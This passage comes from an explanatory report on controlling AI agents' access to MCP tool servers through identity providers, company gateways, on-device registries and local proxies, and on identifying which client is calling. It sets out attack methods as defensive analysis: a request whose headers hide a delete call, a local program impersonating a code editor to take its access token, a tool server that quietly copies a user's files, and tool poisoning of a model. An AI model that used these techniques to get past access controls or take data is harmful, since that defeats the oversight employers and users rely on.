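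Some products already go further than the draft. FinWave Japan reports that Okta logs both the employee and the agent. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that the access token also identified both in tests on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. This works if the company registers each agent separately, which the extension doesn't require.

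### People without an employer

None of this helps a freelancer who uses four client applications and ten tool servers. Nobody administers an identity provider for the freelancer, and Anthropic offers the feature only on its Team and Enterprise plans. The freelancer still has to manage the 40 grants one at a time.

The method could also work without an employer. Parecki and colleagues describe a mail program that uses a person's existing sign-in to reach a separate calendar service without another consent page. A large consumer sign-in service could in principle do the same for AI applications, and could show people all their connections in one place. But the authorization servers would have to trust that service, and without an employer's administrator to write the policy, individuals would have to write their own or accept one from the company that runs the sign-in service.

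The MCP documentation describes ordinary consent as ideal for individuals because it leaves them in control of their data. That is fair for someone with two or three connections, but less convincing for someone with 40. It also shows that the extension gives control to the organisation rather than the individual. Employees and employers usually both want a former colleague's access to end, but an administrator may already have connected an agent to the work mailbox of an employee who would prefer not to connect one.

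### How quickly removal takes effect

According to the same documentation, removing an employee at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". This is true of new identity assertion grants, because the identity provider can refuse the next request, but not of documents already issued. The tool server normally accepts an access token until it expires, without checking with the identity provider whether Ana still works there.

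The draft also lets a client application submit an unexpired identity assertion grant again to obtain a fresh access token. Suppose an administrator removes Ana at 17:00, and her editor received a five-minute grant a moment earlier. The editor can exchange it as late as 17:05. If the resulting access token lasts 24 hours, the editor can keep using the bug tracker until 17:05 the next day. The longest possible delay is therefore the lifetime of the grant plus the lifetime of the access token:

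| Settings | Identity assertion grant | Access token | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example values in the draft | 5 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes |
| One-hour access token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Amazon test | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

An application usually exchanges the grant at once, so the delay is close to the lifetime of the access token. This matches the Amazon test, where Okta refused new requests about one second after an administrator removed a user's permission to use the agent, and the tokens already issued expired in under five minutes. Each grant in that test could be used only once.

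The employer sets only some of these values. Anthropic explains that the identity provider sets the lifetime of the identity assertion grant, while the tool server's authorization server sets the lifetime of the access token. An employer with ten tool servers may therefore have ten different delays, and the longest one determines when a former employee's last access ends.

Short token lifetimes add little delay when everything works. Claude keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to obtain new grants without asking the user to sign in. In the Amazon test, the additional steps took about 0.6 seconds of a request that lasted about 30 seconds. But with five-minute tokens, a failure at the identity provider would stop agents across the company within minutes, whereas with 24-hour tokens most of them could keep working until the next day. For most work, a delay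 of a few minutes before access ends seems acceptable. If the company suspects an employee of theft, even five minutes may be too long, because an agent can copy many records in that time. The employer would then also have to close the person's accounts at the services.

The calculation covers only connections made through the extension. According to Parecki and colleagues, the authorization server should not issue a refresh token in this exchange, because the application could then renew its access without returning to the identity provider. Permissions that employees granted through ordinary consent before the company adopted the extension may still have such tokens, and keys pasted into settings files don't depend on the identity provider. A company that switches to the extension still has to find and cancel those older permissions at each service.

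## The case for control by a gateway

A gateway sits between client applications and tool servers, so it can receive every tool call that follows a connection, while an identity provider receives none of them. The gateway checks each call against the company's policy, forwards those the policy allows and keeps a record.

If every application must go through the gateway, the company can enforce rules that neither the applications nor the servers support. Even if a token permits deletion, as one with GitHub's `repo` scope does, the gateway can leave the deletion tool out of the list it gives to every application. It can also refuse any call to that tool, however strict or lax the application's own controls are.

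A gateway also reduces the number of connections. For the employer with 500 staff, each of the 4,000 installations needs one link instead of six. The gateway needs one entry for each of the six servers, so removing a server takes one change. The employer can also cut off a former employee faster, because the gateway can refuse the person's next call even if their access token has not expired. There may be a short delay, because a system that remembers the result of a token check for 60 seconds will accept a cancelled token for up to that long (Körbächer, 2026, *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*).

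A gateway also handles both the read and the write when an agent copies a customer's record from the sales database into a public bug report, so it could scan the write for customer data. But it normally doesn't have the user's conversation with the model, which might show whether the user wanted the transfer.

### Interactive users and automated callers

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway that a company has put in front of dozens of its tool servers. They don't name the company, though two of them give PayPal email addresses. Before the gateway, each team chose its own access rules. Some servers required no credential, others shared one key among all callers, and a few used OAuth. Finding out who had used which tool meant matching logs from a dozen systems. When an employee left, someone had to contact every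 server team.

The gateway treats interactive users and automated callers differently. Kumar and colleagues use a tool server for Office 365 to explain why. An employee who asks an assistant to summarise unread mail should reach only their own mailbox. A nightly job that compiles a calendar digest has nobody present to sign in, so it uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Both callers use the same tool server address. The gateway identifies the kind of caller from the credential presented, then selects the right credential for the service behind the tool server.

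This division limits what an automated caller can do. Getting a token for a person's mailbox requires a sign-in, which the gateway offers only to users. Automated callers can use keys and service-account credentials, which don't carry a person's identity. A badly configured nightly job therefore can't obtain a token in an employee's name, but it could still read that employee's mail if the company had given the service account access to every mailbox.

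### Three paths through the gateway

Kumar and colleagues describe three paths, which they generalise from a tool server for a data warehouse (a database that a company uses for analysis).

On the first path, users act as themselves. Ana signs in through the company's sign-in system, and the gateway keeps the resulting access token. Her client application receives only a session identifier, which is meaningless outside the gateway, and sends it with every call. The gateway looks up Ana's token, renews it if it has expired, and forwards the call. The warehouse then applies Ana's own permissions. Someone who stole the identifier could still make calls as Ana, but only through the gateway, where the company's rules apply and an administrator can cancel the session.

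The second path is for automation. A nightly job signs in with its service account and sends the gateway only that account's credential. The warehouse requires a separate key, which the company gave to the gateway when it added the server. The gateway attaches the key as it forwards the call, so the job never has it.

The third path lets a user act through a service account. If Ben in sales needs a report that only a service account can produce, he signs in as himself. The gateway identifies him from his session and checks whether he may use that service account. If so, it attaches the account's credential and records both identities. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

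| Path | Client application holds | Gateway holds | Identity the warehouse receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acts as themselves | Session identifier | User's access token | User |
| Automation uses a service account | Service account's credential for the gateway | Key for the warehouse | Service account |
| User acts through a service account | Session identifier | User's access token and service account's credential for the warehouse | Service account |

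The check on the third path prevents a confused deputy. Without it, anyone who could reach the tool would gain all the service account's privileges. The gateway has to make the check before it attaches the credential.

However, the check determines only whether Ben may use the service account, not what he may do with it. The warehouse applies the service account's permissions to his request. If that account can read sales figures for every region, so can Ben, unless the tool limits him. The company therefore needs service accounts with narrow permissions. It also needs the gateway's log, because the request that reaches the warehouse doesn't identify Ben. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, the gateway can use a token that identifies both.

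Kumar and colleagues say that their system is in production, that staff reach it through one shared connector for the web and one for the desktop, and that they answered a security review's question about what every agent had done for every user in the previous month with one query of the unified log. But they give no figures for the number of calls, the delay the gateway adds, the misuse it has blocked or the time it takes to remove a former employee's access. They base their comparison of a gateway with separately protected servers on the design rather than on data. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the system prevents harm, though it is good evidence that a company can build one.

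They are also describing their own work, so their account of the difficulties is more persuasive than their account of the benefits. They write that the hardest part was organisational, because every server team had to agree to use the gateway instead of its own access controls.

### Rules based on request headers

Körbächer gives the example of a security team that might want to allow no more than ten `execute_sql` calls per customer per minute, and none in a certain region from test machines. Much ordinary web infrastructure can't read the body of a request, so such rules were hard to enforce until the July revision added the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. A tool server can also mark simple arguments, such as the region, for the client application to copy into further headers. Load balancers and firewalls can apply rules to headers, although they still have to decrypt the connection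 first.

The client application writes these headers, so a faulty or malicious one could write something false:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_issues

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_issue",
    "arguments": { "issue": 412 }
  }
}
```

A gateway that reads only the headers would treat this as a harmless request for a list. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers and body don't match. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) advises companies to treat such a mismatch as a security event, not just a badly formed request.

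Earlier versions of the protocol don't require this comparison, so a client using one can send unchecked headers. The specification says gateways with header rules should reject requests that use these versions. A company that can't yet cut off its older clients could instead send their requests to a gateway that reads the body, as Körbächer suggests.

An operator can easily apply the version check too narrowly. In Körbächer's sample configuration, which he calls illustrative, the check covers only requests with a region header that begins with `eu-`. A request without that header goes to the default route, which has no version check. A rule can also miss requests because the client application encodes header values that contain characters outside basic English text. For example, a rule for "São Paulo" never matches unless the gateway decodes the header first.

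Even an accurate tool name may reveal little about what a call will do. `execute_sql` could read one row or delete a whole table with the same `Mcp-Name` header. Copying arguments into headers helps only with simple values. Those values come from the model or the client application, and the specification forbids gateways and servers to trust them for security decisions. If a header identifies a customer's account, the server must check separately that the caller has access to it. Nwodo and Garg therefore describe header rules as a coarse filter and say that the tool has to authorise the actual operation against the real arguments.

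They also advise having the gateway log the calls it refuses. Those calls never reach the tool server, so they would otherwise go unrecorded, and they may be the most important ones in an investigation.

### Cloudflare's portals and Microsoft's internal practice

Two large companies have described similar arrangements, and both sell products for governing MCP. Cloudflare, a network and security company, sells a gateway called a server portal. According to Cloudflare's *MCP server portals*, users add one address to their client application and sign in through their employer's identity provider. The portal then offers tools from all the servers the user is allowed to use. An administrator can switch off the `delete_issue` tool once for everyone who uses the portal.

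By default, users also sign in to each tool server with their own account. If an administrator turns this setting off, the portal uses the administrator's credential for everyone, which resembles the third path in Kumar and colleagues' design. The tool server then receives the same identity whoever makes the call, so the policy on who may use the server has to replace the service-account check in that design.

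For most servers, the portal updates its list of tools about every two hours and, by default, switches on any new ones. A deletion tool that a server's developer adds in the morning could be available to the whole company by lunchtime. Administrators can change this so that new tools stay hidden until somebody approves them. Some stricter sign-in rules, such as requiring a separate second factor for one sensitive server, don't apply when users reach that server through the portal.

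Cloudflare uses its own products to govern MCP for staff in engineering, product, sales, marketing and finance (Cloudflare, 2026). Besides a gateway, it uses WriteGuard, a control that runs inside its internal tool servers (Gerstenhaber and Johnson, *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*). WriteGuard gives each tool a risk level. It lets reads through, adds a record of the responsible agent to permitted writes, and can block critical actions before they run. Because it runs on the server, users can't avoid it by switching to another client application.

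In February 2026, Microsoft described its internal approach, which recommends putting every remote tool server behind a gateway that authenticates callers, limits how often they call and keeps logs. Before approving a server, reviewers look at its tools, the data it handles and the permissions it needs. Client applications compare the tool descriptions they receive with the approved ones, and a change can pause risky actions until someone reviews it. This comparison would catch the altered description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. Microsoft can also respond to a problem in stages, for example by blocking destructive calls while still allowing reads.

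Microsoft's account mixes current practice with plans. Microsoft claims "no direct calls and no blind spots", but only recommends the gateway. It is still "working toward" complete logs of tool calls, and it describes automatic blocking of unknown servers as part of its ideal state. It reports faster reviews and fewer unapproved servers but gives no figures, and the account also promotes its own product, Agent 365. Like Cloudflare, Microsoft combines the gateway with other controls, including user consent in the client application and isolated containers for local servers.

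### Connections that bypass the gateway

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. An employee can start a local tool server on a laptop, and its messages never leave the machine. They can also add an unapproved remote server to their code editor, often with one line of settings, or connect directly to an approved server, which bypasses the gateway's rules and log. Cloudflare warns in its documentation that a user whom its portal blocks from a server can still connect through the server's own address, unless the server itself refuses.

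Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe how a company can detect some of these unmanaged connections. Software on each managed computer sends web traffic through Cloudflare's network, which decrypts it and looks for the header that states the MCP version. An administrator can then block any MCP request that didn't come from a portal:

```
experimental.is_mcp == true and not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")
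Action: Block
```

This is better than searching for web addresses that contain "mcp", because a tool server can have any address. It still misses local servers, traffic that the company doesn't decrypt, and computers that don't send their traffic through Cloudflare. If an employee installs four of their eight client applications on a personal desktop computer, the rule may cover only the other four. It would also miss requests that an agent makes through GitHub's `gh` program, because they are not MCP requests and lack the header.

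For remote servers, making the server refuse direct calls is more reliable. In Kumar and colleagues' design, tool servers use a shared software kit to verify tokens that the gateway issued. A client application that connects directly has no such token, so the server can refuse it, whichever computer it runs on. This works for servers that the company builds itself. Some of the company's observability servers, which monitor its systems, are an exception because they require no credential. The gateway can record who calls them, but only network restrictions could stop someone from calling them directly.

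Outside services are harder to close off. A company that uses someone else's bug tracker can't install its own software kit there. According to Gerstenhaber and Johnson, the server could accept connections only from the gateway's network addresses, or require authorization that the employer manages. If the service's operator supports neither, Ana can still connect her editor through the ordinary consent page.

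Local servers need a different approach. Cloudflare's *MCP governance* recommends using remote servers instead, because companies find it difficult to audit data that passes through local ones or to verify their code. This advice is reasonable for a shared database but less useful for a tool that edits files on the user's computer. The client application can block local servers, as Claude Code does with its managed lists, and a company can also run a gateway on the user's computer. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues more generally that companies should enforce rules beyond the gateway, at the earliest points they can trust.

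### One store of many credentials

If a gateway keeps an access token for each of 500 employees at each of six services, it holds 3,000 tokens, as well as the keys for service accounts. Someone who breaks into it may be able to act as anyone in the company. Attackers have targeted LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use mainly to send requests to language models, but which also stores keys and connects to MCP tool servers.

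On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public index for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. The code searched the computers it was installed on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that, according to security researchers, the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

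This incident is only partial evidence against gateways. Some people may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, because other programs include it. The malicious code took whatever secrets it found on a machine, whether or not the machine ran a gateway. Customers who used LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected, because that image pins its components to specific versions.

LiteLLM disclosed a more directly relevant flaw in April. When the gateway checked a caller's key, it put the key into a database query unsafely, so an attacker without a valid account could send a specially written key and change what the query did. According to OSV (2026), this could expose the credentials that the gateway manages. Citing the security company Sysdig, SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers used the flaw within days to reach database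 tables with sensitive information. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Update* that the practical effect depends on how each customer had set up the gateway and what it stored.

Another flaw came from LiteLLM's support for MCP. The gateway let users test a tool server before saving its settings, which for a local server include the command that starts it. The gateway ran whatever command it received, so anyone with a valid key, even one with few permissions, could run commands on the gateway's machine. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that attackers needed no key if they combined this flaw with one in another component. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were exploiting the MCP flaw, but no details of the attacks are public.

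Supporters of gateways can reply that without one, the credentials would still exist, copied into settings files on thousands of installations. A single theft there would expose less, but thefts would probably be easier. A gateway also gives the company one program to repair. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.7, available by 20 April, seven weeks before CISA confirmed attacks on the second one. But attackers exploited the first flaw within days of its disclosure, so a company that updates its gateway once a month could have updated too late.

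A company can also limit what a thief could steal from the gateway. Kumar and colleagues describe a gateway that exchanges the user's existing sign-in token for a token to the service behind the tool server, with no second consent page. A thief gets less if those tokens are short-lived and the gateway doesn't keep them for long. It is harder to avoid storing keys for service accounts, so those keys need narrow permissions. Companies can also keep the gateway off the public internet. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe is moving to private tunnels, which remove its public entrance, but it must still check the credential on every request.

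Concentration also makes outages more serious. If the gateway fails, all 500 employees lose all six tool servers, even though the servers still work. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time would add almost nine hours of downtime a year. Running several copies reduces this risk, and the July revision makes that easier. But copies that use session identifiers, as in Kumar and colleagues' design, need to share a token store, which can also fail.

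A slow gateway can be as much of a problem as a broken one. One task may involve dozens of tool calls, and each must wait for a decision. Nwodo and Garg warn that if the authorization check takes more than a few milliseconds, teams will bypass it, usually by giving agents a broad permanent credential. An emergency bypass for outages creates the same danger if the company leaves it open afterwards.

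## The case for control on the user's own device

When a code editor calls a tool server on the same computer, the call doesn't pass through a company gateway. The operating system runs both programs and decides which files each may open. If it also carried the messages between them, it could apply one set of rules to all AI applications on the computer, whichever companies made them.

Control on the user's own device would help people without an employer, such as freelancers, who have no identity provider or gateway. Phones and computers already control access to cameras and microphones this way. The user changes a setting in one place, and no cloud service has to store credentials or receive the data.

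The operating system can also confine a local tool server, which otherwise has the same access to files as the user. Running the server under a separate account can stop it from reading private keys on the laptop. An identity provider can't do this, though it can refuse to approve an access token for the server.

### How a tool call passes through Windows

Windows has a feature of this kind, the on-device agent registry. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview of it in November 2025, arguing that applications and middleware alone can't provide the security, consent and control that agents need. The registry lists the tool servers available on a computer, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. It comes with a proxy, a program that carries messages between client applications and those servers.

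A developer can include a tool server in an app package, in a format called MSIX. Microsoft explains that Windows then registers the server when the user installs the app and unregisters it when the user uninstalls the app. A user can also register a remote server with a command:

```
odr.exe mcp add --uri https://bugs.example.com/mcp
```

The package for a local server has to list the server's tools in advance, and Microsoft says this list must exactly match the one the server returns when it runs. The altered description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration would break this rule, but an attacker could still publish a new version of the package with a new list.

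Suppose Ana's code editor uses the registry to reach a bug tracker:

1. The editor runs `odr.exe list` and receives the registered servers, each with a command for connecting to it.
2. The editor runs the command for the bug tracker, which starts the Windows proxy instead of the server itself.
3. The proxy identifies the program that started it and checks the administrator's policies.
4. The proxy checks whether Ana has allowed this editor to use this server. If she hasn't, Windows asks her.
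5. If she agrees, the proxy passes messages between the editor and the server and logs every interaction.

### Where Windows keeps the user's answer

Origin's *ODR* (2026) explains the fourth step in more detail. Origin's researchers took apart the software in a preview version of Windows and found a database of consent decisions. Each entry links a user, a client application and a tool server. In simplified form, Ana's entries might be:

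| User | Client application | Tool server | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Code editor | Bug tracker | Always allow |
| Ana | Code editor | Weather | Ask again |
| Ana | Chat app | Bug tracker | Ask again |

If the decision is "always allow", the proxy continues without a prompt. Only the Windows system account can open the database, so an agent running under Ana's account can't edit it to approve a server. Many client applications keep their own server lists in ordinary files, which lack this protection.

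An entry can also cover access to files, the only such resource in the version Origin examined. The database couldn't store a rule about a single tool. Ana could stop her editor from using the bug tracker, but she couldn't let it read bug reports while forbidding it to call `delete_issue`. For that she would still depend on the editor's settings or the tracker.

The registry doesn't reduce the number of decisions either. With four client applications and six servers, Ana may have to answer 24 prompts on each computer, or 48 on two. The benefit is that each computer keeps the answers in one place. Origin also found functions that clear every decision about one server or one application. If Ana uninstalls a packaged server, it disappears from the registry for all four applications, so removing it from both computers takes two changes instead of eight.

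### Settings for users and administrators

Windows turns these features off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that only an administrator of the computer can turn them on, and that this turns them on for all its users. Each agent then has its own settings page, where the user selects the tool servers it may use. The user also chooses whether the agent may open the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders always, only after asking each time, or never.

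An employer can set policies for a whole computer. Microsoft lists one policy for all agent connectors and another for remote ones. The employer can force either policy on or off, or leave the choice to the user. A third policy sets the minimum level of security. As of April 2026, these policies worked only in preview versions of the Enterprise, Education and IoT editions, not in Windows Pro, which many small companies use.

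None of the three policies names a particular server or tool, so an employer can't allow the bug tracker but block the weather server by turning connectors on or off. It could instead control which packages its staff install, using the software that already manages their computers.

The third policy also has a "bypass" setting. Origin found that this setting skips the remaining checks for servers that don't come in an MSIX package. An administrator who chose it to get an old server working would also remove the consent prompt for other servers without an MSIX package.

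### What a contained server can still do

By default, Windows runs registered local servers in a separate session under a separate account, which Microsoft calls containment. A contained server has no direct access to the user's files, settings, credentials or open windows, but it can use the internet and run programs in its own environment.

Containment would stop a malicious weather server from searching Ana's settings files for keys, but not from keeping whatever the model sends it in a tool call.

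Many existing servers also don't qualify for containment. A contained server must be a Windows executable in a package that establishes its identity. Developers often distribute local servers as Python or JavaScript programs, which they would have to repackage. Windows also supports bundles, a simpler format for distributing servers, but it can't contain a server installed directly from one. Such a server stays out of the registry unless the user turns on the setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

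### One file permission for every server in an application

Under the rule for file access, a permission can cover more than the user expects. Suppose Ana's editor uses six contained servers, including one that searches her notes and another that reports the weather.

1. The notes server's package declares that it needs her Documents folder.
2. Windows asks Ana for permission, and she agrees because she wants to search her notes.
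3. Windows gives the permission to the editor, not to the notes server.
4. Every server that the editor uses in that session, including the weather server, can now open the files.
5. The weather server copies the files and sends them over the internet to its developer.

The last step doesn't involve a tool call, so the editor has nothing to show Ana for approval and the proxy has no message to log. Because the settings page treats the six folders as a group, one answer could open all six to six servers when only one server needed one folder.

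Separate permissions for each server would not remove all of the danger, because tool poisoning could still make the model copy a note into a weather request. But that attack works only if the model follows the planted instructions, and the editor or the proxy could detect the call. Under the current rule, the weather server can read the files directly. This permission is not granular, although Microsoft says in its own principles that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

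Ana can limit the damage by using untried servers in a different client application, such as her chat app, because the editor's permission doesn't apply there. She can also set the editor to ask every time, but she still couldn't approve only the notes server.

### A preview with few confirmed users

The registry still seems to be in preview. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) started offering it to people who test early versions of Windows. The documentation still described it as prerelease software in May 2026, and there has been no sign of a general release since.

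In that documentation, Microsoft says GitHub Copilot's agent mode supports tool servers on Windows in the code editors Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code. The 2025 announcement also described Claude, Manus and Microsoft 365 Copilot using a built-in server that finds and manages files. An application that uses this server doesn't necessarily send its other tool calls through the registry.

Microsoft may also have changed its priorities. In July 2026, its page *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* led with the registry. By November, *Build and run agents locally on Windows* led with a newer feature, Microsoft Execution Containers, and didn't mention the registry. This is weak evidence, because these are different language versions of one page and a translation can be out of date.

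Execution Containers limit which files and network addresses an agent, or the code it runs, can reach. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview in June, and Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reports that they were generally available by October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's post about the release, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but Windows blocks it from changing those settings.

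Control on the user's device covers commands that the registry misses, such as `gh` when an agent runs it in a shell. A container can restrict the shell. GitHub's command-line agent already uses one to limit what model-generated code can do.

However, containers don't give the user a single set of choices, because the developer of each application or an administrator sets the limits. Four applications may therefore have four different policies. The limits described so far also apply to files and addresses, not actions. If a container lets an agent reach the bug tracker's address, the agent can read and delete reports there, as far as its access token allows.

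### One local proxy for several applications

People can get some of the same benefits from a local proxy without waiting for operating system support. The proxy is an ordinary program that runs on the user's computer and connects to all their tool servers, so each client application needs only the proxy's address.

*One Endpoint, Every Client* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a proxy of this kind called mcpproxy. Dumbris, who develops the proxy, uses five client applications and ten tool servers, which would require up to 50 entries in five settings files without it. The proxy imports those files and merges duplicates. It doesn't offer an imported server's tools until the user approves the server.

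For the employee with 48 connections, running a local proxy on each computer would change the work as follows:

| | Separate settings | Local proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to maintain | 8 × 6 = 48 | 2 × (4 + 6) = 20 |
| Changes needed to remove one server | 8 | 2 |
| Places to replace a service's key | 8 | 2 |

The proxy also reduces the number of forgotten credentials. Once the user has deleted the old entries, the client applications no longer hold keys for the tool servers. If the employee stops using a coding agent, no key for the bug tracker remains in its settings.

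For an employer with 500 such employees, control on each user's device would cut the number of changes needed to remove one server from 4,000 to 1,000. At two minutes each, those 1,000 changes would take about 33 hours. A company gateway would need only one change.

The proxy's biggest weakness is that it treats all client applications alike. In April 2026, every application connected to mcpproxy received the full list of servers. Dumbris planned separate profiles so that, for example, a code editor could receive only coding tools. Each profile would have its own address, but an application could use another application's address unless the proxy also required a credential.

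Dumbris's sample settings use the same address for every application and contain no credential. Unless the proxy checks more than the name an application gives itself, it can't prove which application made a call, and other programs on the computer may be able to call it too. The bug tracker receives all the calls under the proxy's credential, so its log doesn't show which application made each call, as with any shared key.

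A shared list also removes the protection of keeping untried servers in a separate application, and it may make the applications' own controls less precise. With mcpproxy, a client application starts with one tool, which finds the others when the model needs them. An employer's list of approved servers would then contain only the proxy, and approving the proxy would approve every server behind it.

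### Connections that the device doesn't control

The registry and a local proxy both depend on a client application that runs on the computer. Microsoft's sample application finds tool servers by starting `odr.exe`, which a web page or a phone app can't do. Some chat apps also connect to remote tool servers from their maker's data centre, even when the user types into a desktop window. If the employee's chat app works this way, 12 of the 48 connections bypass both computers. A rule on the laptop wouldn't stop that app from deleting a bug report with its own access token.

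Choices also stay on the computer where the user made them. Origin found the consent database in a folder on the local disk, so the employee with a laptop and a desktop would have to make each choice twice. A service that copied the choices between computers could solve this, but the user would then depend on the cloud again.

Even on Windows, a client application can start a local server directly from its own settings file. Origin notes that developers don't have to register their servers. The registry's prompts, containment and logs don't apply to a server started this way. An employer that forces agent connectors off probably wouldn't stop it either, because those policies control the registry. Windows can't easily block every unregistered server, because a tool server is an ordinary program that exchanges MCP messages. But it could confine the application that starts the server if that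 application runs in an Execution Container.

Microsoft is also giving employers a way to find agents on their staff's computers, through its management product Agent 365. Microsoft began with the open-source agent OpenClaw and planned to add others, including Claude Code. This may help an employer discover unmanaged connections, but it doesn't help the freelancer.

Other operating systems have some of the same parts. macOS asks the user before an application opens folders such as Documents. Android's AppFunctions feature lets an app offer named functions to an assistant on the same phone. Linux users can run a tool server in a container or under a separate account. The macOS and Linux controls apply to programs and files, so they don't give the user a common list of tool servers. Mcpproxy can supply that list on both systems, but the user has to set up any containment separately.

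## Can a tool server know which client is calling, and for whom?

Suppose Ana's employer wants to let her code editor write bug reports, but let her chat app, which also reads web pages, only read the reports. Both applications act for Ana and call the same bug tracker. If the chat app, or a malicious program on her laptop, can impersonate the editor, it gets the editor's permissions and the rule fails. A rule that forbids background agents to delete reports also fails if the bug tracker can't distinguish an agent's request from Ana's own.

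Some services already accept only certain client applications. According to Maxim AI, which sells a gateway, Figma's remote tool server accepts only applications listed in Figma's own catalogue. A company that puts a gateway in front of that server may need Figma to list the gateway. Figma would then identify the gateway but not the applications behind it.

### Four identities behind one call

A single tool call can involve four identities:

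| Identity | Example | Where a request may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ana | User field in the access token |
| Client application | Her code editor | Client identifier in the token, or a name in the request's metadata |
| Agent | A background agent that sorts bug reports | Actor field in the token, if it has one |
| Running program | The copy of the editor open on her laptop | A signature made with a key that only this copy holds |

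One editor can run several agents, and Ana may have the editor installed on two computers. The running program may not be the editor.

The name in the metadata is the weakest evidence, because the application supplies it itself. A client identifier in a signed token is better, because the authorization server put it there. But an ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, so the identifier shows only which application the server issued the token for, and a different program may be using it now. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate.

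### Three levels of impersonation

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol rank impersonation attacks by their cost to the attacker and the difficulty of preventing them.

The easiest attack uses a false web address and exploits the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found, an authorization server that accepts any return address. The attacker registers a client under a trusted name such as Claude Desktop, so the user thinks they are approving the real application. An authorization server can prevent this by accepting return addresses only on domains it trusts.

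A more expensive attack requires a malicious program on the user's computer. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, explain why metadata documents can't stop it. Applied to Ana's editor, the attack works like this:

1. The malicious program opens the bug tracker's consent page and gives the address of the real editor's metadata document as its own identifier.
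2. The authorization server fetches the document. It is genuine, and it lists a return address on the user's own computer, such as `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`.
3. Ana sees the editor's name on the consent page and agrees.
4. Her browser sends the code to port 3000, where the malicious program is waiting.
5. The program exchanges the code for an access token in the editor's name.

PKCE doesn't help, because the malicious program started the sign-in and generated the secret itself. The specification requires the consent page to show the host in the return address, and recommends an extra warning when an application has only local addresses. But the real editor uses the same local address, so Ana would see the same page and warning either way.

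The hardest attack is to get a trusted authority to certify a malicious program as genuine. The maintainers consider this extremely difficult because the attacker would have to subvert the authority's checks.

Applications that run on their maker's servers are easier to identify. The maker can keep a private key there, publish the matching public key through the metadata document and sign each request for a token. A chat app that connects from a data centre can therefore offer stronger proof of its identity than a code editor on a laptop, where other programs may be able to read the editor's secrets.

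### Signed software statements

To make local impersonation harder, the maintainers propose signed software statements, in which the application's maker vouches for it:

1. The company that makes the editor publishes a set of public keys.
2. Ana signs in to her account with that company through the editor.
3. The company's server issues a short-lived signed statement that the client is its editor.
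4. The editor includes the statement when it asks the bug tracker's authorization server for access.
5. The authorization server checks the signature against the published keys.

The second step is the weak point because it shows that Ana has an account with the company, but not that the program she signed in through is the real editor. A malicious program could imitate the sign-in window. Carleton and Parecki also acknowledge that an attacker could forward requests to the company's signing service. Software statements therefore make the attack harder but don't rule it out.

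### Attestation of the running program

Attestation addresses that weakness with evidence about the software itself, which Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity already provide for phone apps. Carleton and Parecki describe a process in which the app maker's server would check this evidence and issue a signed credential that the app could show to an authorization server. They note that these attestation services are not available everywhere.

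The maintainers would like macOS, Windows and Android to confirm the identity of programs in a similar way. They proposed this before the November 2025 version of the protocol, when nobody had prototyped the connection to OAuth. The Windows agent registry identifies the program that starts its proxy, but uses the result for consent on the same computer. A remote tool server would need signed evidence that it could verify independently.

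*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes a common format for such evidence. Each copy of an application generates its own pair of keys. It sends the public key, with any evidence about its software and hardware, to a server run by the application's maker. That server checks the evidence and signs a statement containing the public key. When the copy contacts an authorization server, it sends the statement and a fresh message signed with its private key. Someone who steals only the statement can't use it without the private key. A tool server can request the same proof.

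This could also help when a laptop is lost. An administrator can't single out that laptop by the address of a metadata document, but if each copy of the editor also has its own key, the administrator could refuse only the lost laptop's key. The design also keeps the maker's server from learning which services the user connects to.

However, the draft doesn't specify what evidence the maker must check, and it allows an application without such a server to check itself. Two valid statements may therefore offer very different levels of assurance, and an authorization server has to decide which makers' checks to trust. Attestation also covers only the software, so a genuine editor would still pass after its model had read a bug report containing malicious instructions.

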